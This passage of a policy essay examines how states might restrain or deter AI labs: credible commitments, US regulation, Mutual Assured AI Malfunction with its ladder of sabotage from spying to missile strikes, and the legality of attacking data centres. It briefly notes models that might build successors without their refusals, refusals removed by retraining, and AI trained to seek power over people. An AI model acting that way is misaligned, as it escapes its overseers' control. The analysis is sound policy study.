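A host that won't stop its lab could still promise not to use the AI to dominate anyone, but the commitment problem would make that promise hard to trust. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable. They consider *costly signals*, which work by imposing a burden on the host, and *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make domination difficult or impossible.

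One kind of costly signal is *tying hands*, which means arranging to suffer consequences for breaking the promise later. Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, so that a president who ignored the law would face a political fight at home. A 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

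With *sunk costs*, the host spends something now to show it is sincere. For example, it could pay for research into making AI systems obey written rules that respect other countries' sovereignty. But Patell and Guest think sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint, because an aggressive government has even more reason to pay. Suppose avoiding an attack on its labs is worth 30 to any American government, and an aggressive one also expects to gain 100 by dominating others later. A peaceful government would pay up to 30 for a signal that prevented the attack, but an aggressive one would pay up to 130, so a rival can't tell them apart by what they spend.

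Tying hands could separate the two, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the 100 gained by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that public anger would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited, and a country that dominated the world would care less about its reputation.

One possible guarantee that the US won't use AI to dominate other countries is to build models that refuse to help with this, even if the US government orders them to. Nobody can yet make refusals fully reliable, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A rival would therefore have to check every powerful model, confirm that nobody later altered it, and rule out other models hidden in secret data centres. It would also need to know that the models wouldn't build a successor that lacked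 these refusals.

Patell and Guest also suggest putting chips in escrow. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked another state, the host country could seize or destroy them. The United States would then lose chips as well as reputation, but the chips might be worth little to a country that already dominated the world. The United States might also retake the chips during the attack.

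A rival could believe a promise was sincere and still doubt that it would last, because presidents change and power can change the people who hold it. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that Barack Obama had reached with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. China would have to expect the same of an AI agreement. Promises can also backfire, since a new rule on AI weapons might convince a rival that the United States was about to have them.

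Several partial measures together might still be enough for a rival that already doubted whether domination was possible.

### Could the host deliver?

Even a willing host government might struggle to restrain its labs. The United States has no general licensing system for training runs, so a president who promised China a halt would need the companies' cooperation, a new law or a contested use of emergency powers. A formal treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

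In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would fill part of the gap. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

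The waiting period would slow a lab without stopping it. If a lab spent six months making each much stronger model and then waited 90 days, it would be waiting about a third of the time. A rival that feared an accident would benefit, because the lab and its evaluators would have time to find problems. A rival that feared domination would benefit less, because the law would not limit what Washington did with a model that passed the tests.

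The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, so some of the resistance would come from outside the labs. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning big companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

Trump's position has shifted. In September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi that month, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told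 foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A foreign government could use these statements to support almost any forecast of American policy.

Trump's condition about China gives Beijing an opening. A lab that waited 90 days could lose most of its roughly three-month lead over the best open Chinese models if Chinese labs didn't wait too. If China accepted the same waiting period and let foreign inspectors into its labs to check it, American opponents of the law would lose one of their best arguments. China hasn't publicly offered to allow such inspections.

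## Can threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

A rival's threat to sabotage a lab might be enough to persuade the host state not to bid for dominance. The best-known plan for such *sabotage deterrence* is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had suggested a similar threat in 2023, when he called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on advanced AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MAIM would only require that rivals can damage each other's AI projects and know that they can, so it would not need a moratorium or treaty.

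### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that no great power would let a rival monopolise superintelligence, because the AI would threaten everyone else whether the rival controlled it or not. They also think sabotage is fairly easy, because a frontier lab depends on huge, exposed data centres and does little to keep out foreign spies. Any state that makes a bid for dominance should therefore expect others to wreck the project before it succeeds. On this view, deterrence will begin to work once states realise they are already vulnerable to each other's sabotage.

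Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is the default and that governments should preserve it. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats these as separate claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A forecast that China would sabotage an American project could be right even if making the sabotage easier would be bad policy for the United States.

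Root's simplest model gives the forecast some support. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Deterrence therefore fails in this model, since both countries carry out sabotage and end up worse off. When Root adds the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, the rivalry becomes less stable.

In April 2025 MIRI asked why states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. As of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened a lab for making its AI too capable. Iran did threaten data centres, but to stop American bombing. It may be that no lab has come close enough to decisive capability, or that states have carried out sabotage in secret.

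### Up the ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly serious steps that a state can take in a dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one with five rungs:

1. Spies find out what the lab is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly disable the cooling or power of a data centre.
4. The rival attacks data centres physically, for example with missiles.
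5. The rival threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. Delaney adds grimmer possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would damage electronics across the country. He thinks China is far less likely to take the most violent steps than to launch cyberattacks.

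Starting with mild measures gives the host state a chance to back down and lets the rival find out whether those measures are enough. But escalating gradually takes time. A rival that began with secret sabotage and waited a month before each further step would fire its first missile after two months. In that time, a lab progressing ten times as fast as before would make what used to be 20 months of progress, unless the earlier attacks had slowed it.

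Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, early attacks can themselves show a state that it has crossed a line, and they argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to trace the attacks. Untraced attacks can do damage, but a lab that blames a spoiled training run on its own engineers will fix the problem and carry on, unaware of any warning. To send one, the rival would have to give up the secrecy that made the attack safe for it.

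Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to stop a limited attack from growing into a war:

- States should explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a lab for the opening of a wider attack.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- They should let rivals inspect AI projects, so that a rival can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.
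- They should agree not to fortify data centres against attack.
- They should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, on whom threats might not work.

The agreement not to fortify data centres follows the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain exposed to the other's missiles. The parallel is incomplete because the treaty discouraged a first strike by protecting each side's ability to retaliate, whereas an agreement to leave data centres exposed would protect the ability to strike first.

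### Disruption in place of retaliation

Under mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine MAIM is named after, a state attacks only if its rival uses nuclear weapons, however many the rival owns. Under MAIM, a state attacks while the rival's lab is still building the AI, because retaliation may be impossible by the time anyone uses it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that this reverses Cold War deterrence. The nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to make one.

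Wildeford and Delaney list features of nuclear deterrence that sabotage of AI lacks or may lack. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see where it came from. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and they would almost certainly cause terrible damage. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves. Most importantly, both sides know this, while few governments have considered MAIM.

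Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM isn't meant to work through retaliation. They suggest that a better comparison is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. They also aim for less than permanent peace, since MAIM would only have to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

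The Iranian case supports only half of the argument for deterrence by sabotage. It shows that states will sabotage and even bomb a project they fear. But in the almost 18 years between Stuxnet's arrival at Natanz and the bombing of June 2025, neither sabotage nor the threat of worse persuaded Iran to give up enrichment. The attackers had to keep attacking, and the conflict grew into open war. A threat against an American lab would also be harder to carry out, because the United States, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

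### Seven conditions

In the essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI sets out seven conditions a threat must meet to deter reliably. He applies them to the United States and China, each of which would both make and receive threats. A red line here means the stage of AI development that would trigger sabotage. The table summarizes MIRI's assessment.

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
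| The target can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because labs can approach it in small steps |
| The rival can monitor the red line | Probably not, since even developers can't fully predict what their models will be able to do |
| The rival can explain the red line clearly | Not yet, because the original proposal doesn't define it precisely |
| The rival can carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
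| The rival is willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, though a gradual ladder might help to show resolve |
| The threatened loss exceeds the gain | Probably not, if the loss is a delay and the gain is world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

MIRI considers the lack of a usable red line the biggest weakness. A threat can have some effect even if the conditions don't all hold perfectly. But the conditions depend on one another, since even a rival highly capable of sabotage can't deter much if it doesn't know when to act.

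### Is automated research a usable red line?

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He argues that such a project would probably need months to reach superintelligence, and that rivals could discover and disrupt it in that time.

MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could respond. Once AI has taken over the research, the lab may be close to building a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, and some forecasters think it could get there too quickly for anyone to react. MIRI also warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. For example, a lab might hand another 5% of its research to AI each month. No single increase would seem to justify a war, but after 20 months AI would be doing all the research.

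Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first objection by saying that most projections leave months or years to act. If the red line still proved too late, they say, inspections could help states enforce an earlier one. They deal less well with gradual progress. A lab could employ people to approve every experiment, so that its research was not fully automated, and still move almost as fast as a lab that let its AI approve them. A rival that cared about speed would have to attack both labs, but a red line at full automation would cover only the second.

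They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive. No foreign power has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. NATO has not announced exactly what would make it shoot one down, but the danger still makes Russia more careful.

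These examples show that vague threats can deter, but in all of them staying well away from the line is easier than it would be for an AI lab. Russia can keep its aircraft at home, and no government has to attack a power grid to do its ordinary work. A lab moves closer to automated research every time it improves its tools, and it will lose customers if it stops while its competitors continue. A vague threat might therefore deter a sudden, obvious leap, such as assigning a new 5-gigawatt site entirely to automated research, but do little to deter steady progress.

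Vagueness also makes a misunderstanding more likely. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia because neither knows when the critical moment has come. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep talking so that each learns what the other would not tolerate. The planned alert channel between Washington and Beijing could carry some of these conversations.

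MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. A rival could monitor this far more easily, because satellites can detect chip factories and large data centres. MIRI accepts that the world would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

A red line against amassing chips comes too late for existing sites, because the leading labs already have the chips. A rival state would have to make them shut down working data centres. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "compellence" and thought it usually harder than deterrence, because the target has to give something up in public. An early red line would work better for the next generation of sites, which are still under construction.

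### Inspections that depend on threats

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so they won't have to rely only on spies. MIRI finds this circular because a state can't threaten a response to automated research unless it can tell when that research is happening. To tell, it needs inspections, which it gets only if the threat already works.

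China might threaten to disable any American site where AI does all the research, and offer to leave the others alone if Washington admits inspectors. Washington can ignore both the threat and the offer if it thinks China can't tell which sites have fully automated their research, and China would then lack the inspections it needs to find out. China could instead threaten things it can see, such as every large data centre or the American power grid. MIRI notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail, and that a state should be very suspicious of what it learns from inspections it has forced on another.

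The threat of sabotage does not depend entirely on inspections, because spies can discover some things without them. If spies had a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous project, and sabotage would then delay it by six months, a host planning such a project would face an expected delay of three months. That gives the threat some force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to grow in this way, starting with what each state can do alone and progressing to an agreed system of verification.

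But inspections would strengthen the threat against the host that admitted them. If they raised the chance of detection to 90%, the expected delay would rise to 5.4 months. A host that intended to cross the line would therefore refuse inspections, while one that didn't might welcome them to prove it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that rejected inspections and fortified its labs would reveal hostile intentions. But a state might also do so for an innocent reason, since inspectors could steal trade secrets or learn what to target. Mutual inspections would at least give each side something in return.

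### Would the host believe the threat?

The RAND critics doubt that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. According to Mazarr, neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are more fragile than this suggests, because hackers can get into most labs and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

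The biggest training runs use a small number of huge sites, so a rival could interrupt one without hitting hundreds of targets. But to keep the host country from finishing the work elsewhere, the rival would also have to disable much of that country's remaining computing power. Blocking the supply of new chips would slow the growth of the host's computing power, but the host could still use the chips it already had.

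The host may also doubt that the rival would carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States can threaten to retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons, against anyone who sabotages its labs. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could also mistake a sincere warning for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little.

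Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of the pursuit of dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. Most governments now see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

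Opinion could change, but it might not change in time. The superpowers took more than 25 years after Hiroshima to reach the treaty on missile defences. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, governments have about a year before the first red line matters.

The threat may also work only until the host gets superintelligence. Mazarr points out that the host might then be able to prevent an attack. A host that expected this would have a reason to hurry, which is the opposite of what MAIM is meant to achieve.

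### Is delay enough?

Threats of sabotage can deter in two ways. *Deterrence by denial* means threatening to make the project fail, and *deterrence by punishment* means threatening to inflict harm that outweighs the project's gains. MAIM relies mostly on denial, at least until the top of its escalation ladder. MIRI notes that denial is usually more stable but works only if failure is close to certain. The evidence on cyberattacks and air strikes suggests that a rival could more confidently threaten to delay a project than to make it fail.

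Suppose a host thinks a bid for dominance has a 60% chance of success, would gain it 100 units if it succeeded and would use up 20 either way. If nobody interferes, the bid is worth 40 on average. Sabotage that halved the chance of success would reduce this to 10, so the host would still go ahead. To deter it by denial alone, the rival would have to push the chance below 20%. If the rival could only halve the chance, but also threatened to do 15 units of damage to ports or power stations, the bid would be worth −5 and the host would do better to stop. Such attacks would be much more likely to start a war than sabotaging a training run would.

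Even this might not deter the host if it feared what the rival would do next. If stopping meant a 10% chance that the rival would dominate it, at a loss of 100, then stopping would be worth −10. Trying for dominance would be better, at −5, as long as it removed that danger. A rival therefore needs to pair its threat with a credible promise to restrain its own labs. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on itself if it were worried enough to attack.

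Rehman and colleagues make a simpler objection to denial. Obeying the threat means giving up the AI programme, whereas sabotage might fail to stop it, so a state has little to lose by ignoring the threat except the money it spends in the meantime. This objection is serious if the threat covers AI development in general, but weaker if the rival threatens only fully automated research, because a state that obeyed could keep its data centres, customers and slower research.

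Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, leaving less for research. If rivals singled out the riskiest methods for sabotage, the state might choose safer ones. And if it continued despite a series of warnings, others would have good evidence of its intentions before deciding whether to escalate.

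This defends MAIM as a way to manage a race, which is less than preventing one. The delay also helps only if someone uses it, for example to negotiate or make AI safer. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would bid for dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response. MIRI accepts that leaders might be too cautious to invest heavily in a project that others would probably sabotage, but thinks they might also take unusual risks if they believed their country's survival was at stake.

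### Delaney's odds

Delaney breaks the forecast behind MAIM into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

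Multiplying the three gives about 25%. On the same numbers, there is about a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States doesn't back down. That outcome need not mean nuclear war, since the United States might simply rebuild and continue. But on these figures, two out of every five successful sabotage campaigns would not make the United States back down.

The 25% estimate leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which Washington believes the threat and never makes the bid. Delaney's second claim holds only if attacks actually cause a delay, so the 25% isn't quite the chance that deterrence works. Delaney recognises that if the United States expected to give way, it might choose not to race, or at least not visibly.

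All three numbers are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to them matter because they are multiplied together. Raising each to 80% gives a combined probability of 51%, while lowering each to 50% gives 12.5%. The claims also affect one another, since China will be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to fight on.

### Deterrence or racing?

MAIM looks more attractive to someone who expects an all-out race without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no state's interest. Advocates of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets a payoff of 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. On these payoffs, a state does better by racing, whatever the other side does.

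Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain dominance. A state then gains nothing by racing if the other holds back. It might still race if it were sure the other would, so each needs a way to influence the other's choice.

Deterrence is one way to make racing less attractive, and it could work even in the original dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but suppose the numbers measured how much each outcome is worth. If a state that raced alone faced a 50% chance of sabotage that left it with 1 instead of 4, racing alone would be worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both states held back.

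Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let labs do dangerous work without giant data centres. Sabotaging those data centres won't stop the improvements. The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer and governments used it to reach an agreement. They think deterrence is most worth trying when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or another state's dominance is close.

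Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn mainly about a world in which only missile threats remain. Labs might become so secure, perhaps with the help of their own AI, that hackers and saboteurs could no longer get in. A rival would then have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. They imagine a state that considers firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes the most advanced AI yet is being trained there. It might make this mistake if its adversary had begun to hide such work. Countries with less skilled hackers would be left with only missile threats sooner than others.

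Threatening sabotage, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposes, could itself make sabotage harder. A lab that expects to be attacked has a strong reason to improve its security, and defending against hackers costs much less than defending against missiles, which might require burying the data centre. Without strict limits on how well labs can protect themselves, rivals would probably lose the option of covert sabotage before that of a violent attack.

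Deterrence might also make AI harder to control, because states that rely on AI to watch and outmanoeuvre their enemies may train it to seek power over people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states might do this even without deterrence. They can't say whether deterrence or racing is more likely to lead to nuclear war, and they prefer international cooperation to both.

### Deterring attacks on one's own labs

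The host state can also try to deter the saboteurs. Gekker and colleagues call for a US strategy against theft, sabotage and coercion aimed at American AI companies. The government would follow a detailed and largely secret policy for responding to different attacks. It would also issue a shorter public statement warning foreign governments of consequences, such as sanctions, without specifying which attack would bring which response.

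Gekker and colleagues argue that foreign governments may now see attacks on American labs as an acceptable risk, because the labs are private and Washington hasn't said how it would respond. They admit that the United States often struggles to prove in public who was behind a major cyberattack, even though it can usually work this out. They also acknowledge that publicly declaring the labs vital to national security could draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are.

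In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, describes two ways the host can discourage attacks besides threatening punishment. It can make attacks less likely to succeed by hiding, hardening or duplicating its facilities. It can also make peace more attractive to the rival, for example by sharing technology or letting the rival see what the labs are doing. Mueller notes that secret attacks are especially hard to deter by punishment, because the host may not know whom to punish.

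The American strategy conflicts with MAIM because it aims to make rivals afraid to sabotage American labs, while MAIM requires the United States to believe that rivals would do so. If Washington convincingly threatened severe retaliation for any attack, China could no longer use the threat of sabotage to restrain an American bid for dominance. Delaney lists the policies that follow from each approach. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places and security below SL5, so that China can see what is happening and disrupt it without missiles. The race instead calls for hardened sites, training spread over many places and a firm promise to retaliate.

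Leaving the labs open to sabotage also exposes them to theft, because a hacker who can corrupt a model's weights can often steal them too. A host could try to guard the weights closely while leaving the power and cooling exposed, so that rivals could stop a project without being able to copy it. But rivals would then have to act openly, because better protection of the weights would also keep out most secret saboteurs. This would bring the world closer to the one that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

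Another compromise would be to punish attacks on ordinary AI services but stay silent about attacks on fully automated research. Gekker and colleagues prefer a vague public statement, which would allow this. But an American president could hardly announce such a policy, because that would amount to telling China when it may attack an American company.

Several RAND researchers would drop threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and protects its own. He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive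 gradually and unevenly, so neither side will face a single moment when it must attack or submit.

If Mazarr is right, a rival has little need for MAIM because it will have time to catch up or adapt. If he is wrong, protecting the labs would take away the rival's means of stopping a project that threatened its survival, leaving it to rely on a promise the host might not keep. The rival might therefore attack before the protection was ready. For example, if the United States planned to harden its data centres over three years, China would have a reason to attack during that time.

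## Does it matter that the developer is a private company?

Private ownership gives a frontier lab little legal protection from a foreign government. In peacetime, an attack on the lab wrongs the country where it happens, regardless of who owns the lab. In wartime, the legality of attacking a data centre depends on what the data centre does. Ownership could matter more to how threatened a rival feels, because a company has its own aims. But the host government can use, restrict or perhaps even seize what the company builds.

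### Sabotage in peacetime

A government that sends agents to destroy something in another country violates that country's sovereignty, even if the target is privately owned. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. A year later the UN Secretary-General ruled that France owed New Zealand an apology and $7 million, although New Zealand had not owned the ship. France compensated Greenpeace separately. If Chinese agents burned down a company's data centre in Texas, China would likewise be legally responsible to the United States.

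The UN Charter also forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an armed attack. A missile strike on a data centre would plainly be a use of force. Threatening one would also break the Charter, which is a difficulty for MAIM because the higher rungs of its escalation ladder rely on such threats.

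Hacking is harder to classify. Lawyers usually ask whether its effects resemble those of a physical attack. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They think such an operation is unlikely to count as a use of force. Many lawyers believe Stuxnet did count, because it broke centrifuges, but no state has officially said so. By the same reasoning, a Chinese operation that spoiled an American model would probably not be a use of force, but one that burned out the lab's chips might be.

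Sabotage short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think coercion depends on the result the attacker intends, and that it matters little whether the corrupted data is private or public. China could secretly make a model worse without forcing Washington to decide anything. Announcing that the attacks would continue until Washington shut the lab down would look much more like coercion. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their demands, but a state that does so may therefore be on weaker legal ground than one that sabotages in secret.

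Governments also disagree about whether breaking into a network violates sovereignty if nothing in it stops working. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three positions. Here is roughly what each implies for an attack on a lab:

| Position | Stealing weights | Secretly corrupting a model | Disabling a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a violation (France, the African Union) | Violation | Violation | Violation |
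| Only damage, lost function or interference with government work is a violation (Japan, most Western states) | No violation | Disputed | Violation |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule for hacking (Britain) | Illegal only if it coerces the government | Illegal only if it coerces the government | Illegal only if it coerces the government |

The United States has avoided committing itself to a strict rule because it would also restrict its own spies. It may therefore have no clear basis for calling the theft of a lab's weights illegal under international law. Kurosaki points out that it would then have no right to take *countermeasures*, which are otherwise illegal acts that the law permits against a state that broke it first. It could still impose sanctions, expel diplomats and prosecute hackers. Washington would probably do those things first, so the lack of a legal basis matters most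 if it wants to hack back or wants its allies to declare jointly that China broke the law.

China would also be in an awkward position, because it has promoted "cyber sovereignty" since 2015. If investigators caught its hackers inside a lab, it would presumably deny responsibility, as it did after the theft of personnel records from the US government.

### Research is not an attack

A rival would probably want to call its sabotage self-defence. International law allows self-defence only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent, and Corn and Jensen think AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the lab's government may never use the model as a weapon. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Osirak, but the Security Council condemned the raid. Corn and Jensen also think AI research mostly doesn't breach other obligations between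 states, so a rival usually couldn't justify hacking the lab as a countermeasure.

A rival that feared an escaped AI might instead plead *necessity*, which can excuse an illegal act if it was the only way to protect a vital interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil before more reached the coast. Nobody protested, and lawyers now cite the bombing as an example of necessity. But the ship was already a wreck and lay outside any country's territory, whereas a data centre in Texas is inside the United States, which would object, and necessity can't excuse aggression against another country.

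A state pleading necessity must also show that the danger is more than a possibility. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that necessity had allowed it to abandon a joint dam project on the Danube, because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were uncertain. A government that gave a lab's project a 30% chance of ending in disaster would struggle to pass that test, even though the risk would be appalling.

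The law therefore favours the host state, which could treat a missile strike on a lab as an armed attack and respond with force. The rival has no right to strike first. A government that believed its survival was at stake might well attack anyway, but it would then have trouble persuading other countries to take its side.

### What counts as a military target

Once a rival fires a missile at another state, the law of war applies too, even if nobody has declared war. It binds both sides equally, whoever was wrong to start the fighting. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains how it would treat a commercial data centre. An enemy may attack the site only if it is a *military objective*, which means that it passes both parts of a test:

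- by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action;
- destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

"Use" refers to what the site does now, and "purpose" to what its owner or the military intends for it later. Ownership is not part of the test. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that a private facility can become a target because of the military work it supports. But a contract between the company and the army isn't enough on its own. Although Amazon sells computing to the Pentagon, Klonowska and Schmitt say an attacker would still have to show that the particular site was serving the military. A site that processed military intelligence would easily pass the first part of the test, while one that only stored park rangers' personnel files would not.

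The Intercept reports that Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana, and that American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up their air strikes on Iran. On Klonowska and Schmitt's analysis, having trained the model in the past would not make the site a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that the site could become one if it were currently training a model in use in military operations, for example to make it better at classifying objects. The site's status could therefore change from one week to the next without a satellite detecting any difference.

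The important case for a rival considering a preventive attack is a model that nobody has used in war yet. Klonowska and Schmitt accept that planned military use can make a site a target, but only if the use is almost certain. An attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian. It also can't bomb the site to find out whether it has a military use, which is roughly how Iranian state television described the attack on Amazon. A lab close to decisive capability could therefore still be legally protected, as long as the military had no definite plans for its model. A rival would most want to attack during this period, before the model was in use.

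Gekker and colleagues recommend a public strategy that declares the labs vital to national security. Such a strategy could weaken this protection a little, because an attacker could quote it as justification. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, advises technology companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites. It also suggests separating military from civilian work where possible, but acknowledges that many companies can't do this.

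### One building, two kinds of work

Lawyers disagree about when it is legal to attack data centres that serve both soldiers and civilians. Moffet and Travers, who take a much stricter view than Klonowska and Schmitt, argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that attacks on data centres are generally illegal and that Iran's attacks on Amazon were likely war crimes. They think bombing a shared hall risks being indiscriminate because a bomb can't hit only the military servers.

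Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers, of which 500 help choose targets and the rest work for banks and hospitals. Under the view that Klonowska and Schmitt attribute to the United States and Israel, the whole building is a military objective. The attacker needn't count the loss of the 9,500 civilian servers, though it must still consider deaths and injuries, including any that follow if a hospital loses its systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must also weigh the civilian servers against the military gain, and must use a more precise method if it has one, such as hacking only the military servers. On Moffet and Travers's reading, the attack would probably be illegal even if the attacker did all this.

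The American view would therefore give an enemy the most freedom to bomb American data centres. It also seems closer to current law, since international lawyers mostly accept that military use makes a whole building a target. Moffet and Travers have a stronger case about the Gulf, where there is no public evidence that the Amazon sites were used for military work. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no military use.

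A site that only trains frontier models would differ from both examples because few hospitals or banks would lose service if it stopped. Civilian harm would therefore rarely make an attack excessive, and the site's protection would depend almost entirely on whether the training counted as military work. If a lab also ran its chatbot on the same chips, an attack would affect more civilians, and the attacker would have to take that into account.

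The lab's staff have stronger protection than its buildings. They are civilians, and an enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. According to Hickey and colleagues, the Red Cross counts an act as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm, would cause it directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. An enemy might argue that refining a model to find targets meets all three conditions. Improving a general model in peacetime does not, so assassinating a lab's leading researchers, one of the possibilities Delaney raises, would be illegal.

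### When does a company act for its government?

A rival might want to hold the host government responsible for what a lab does. Under the usual rules, a government is responsible for a company's acts in three situations:

- The company is using official powers that the law gives it.
- The company is acting on the government's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The government adopts the company's acts as its own afterwards.

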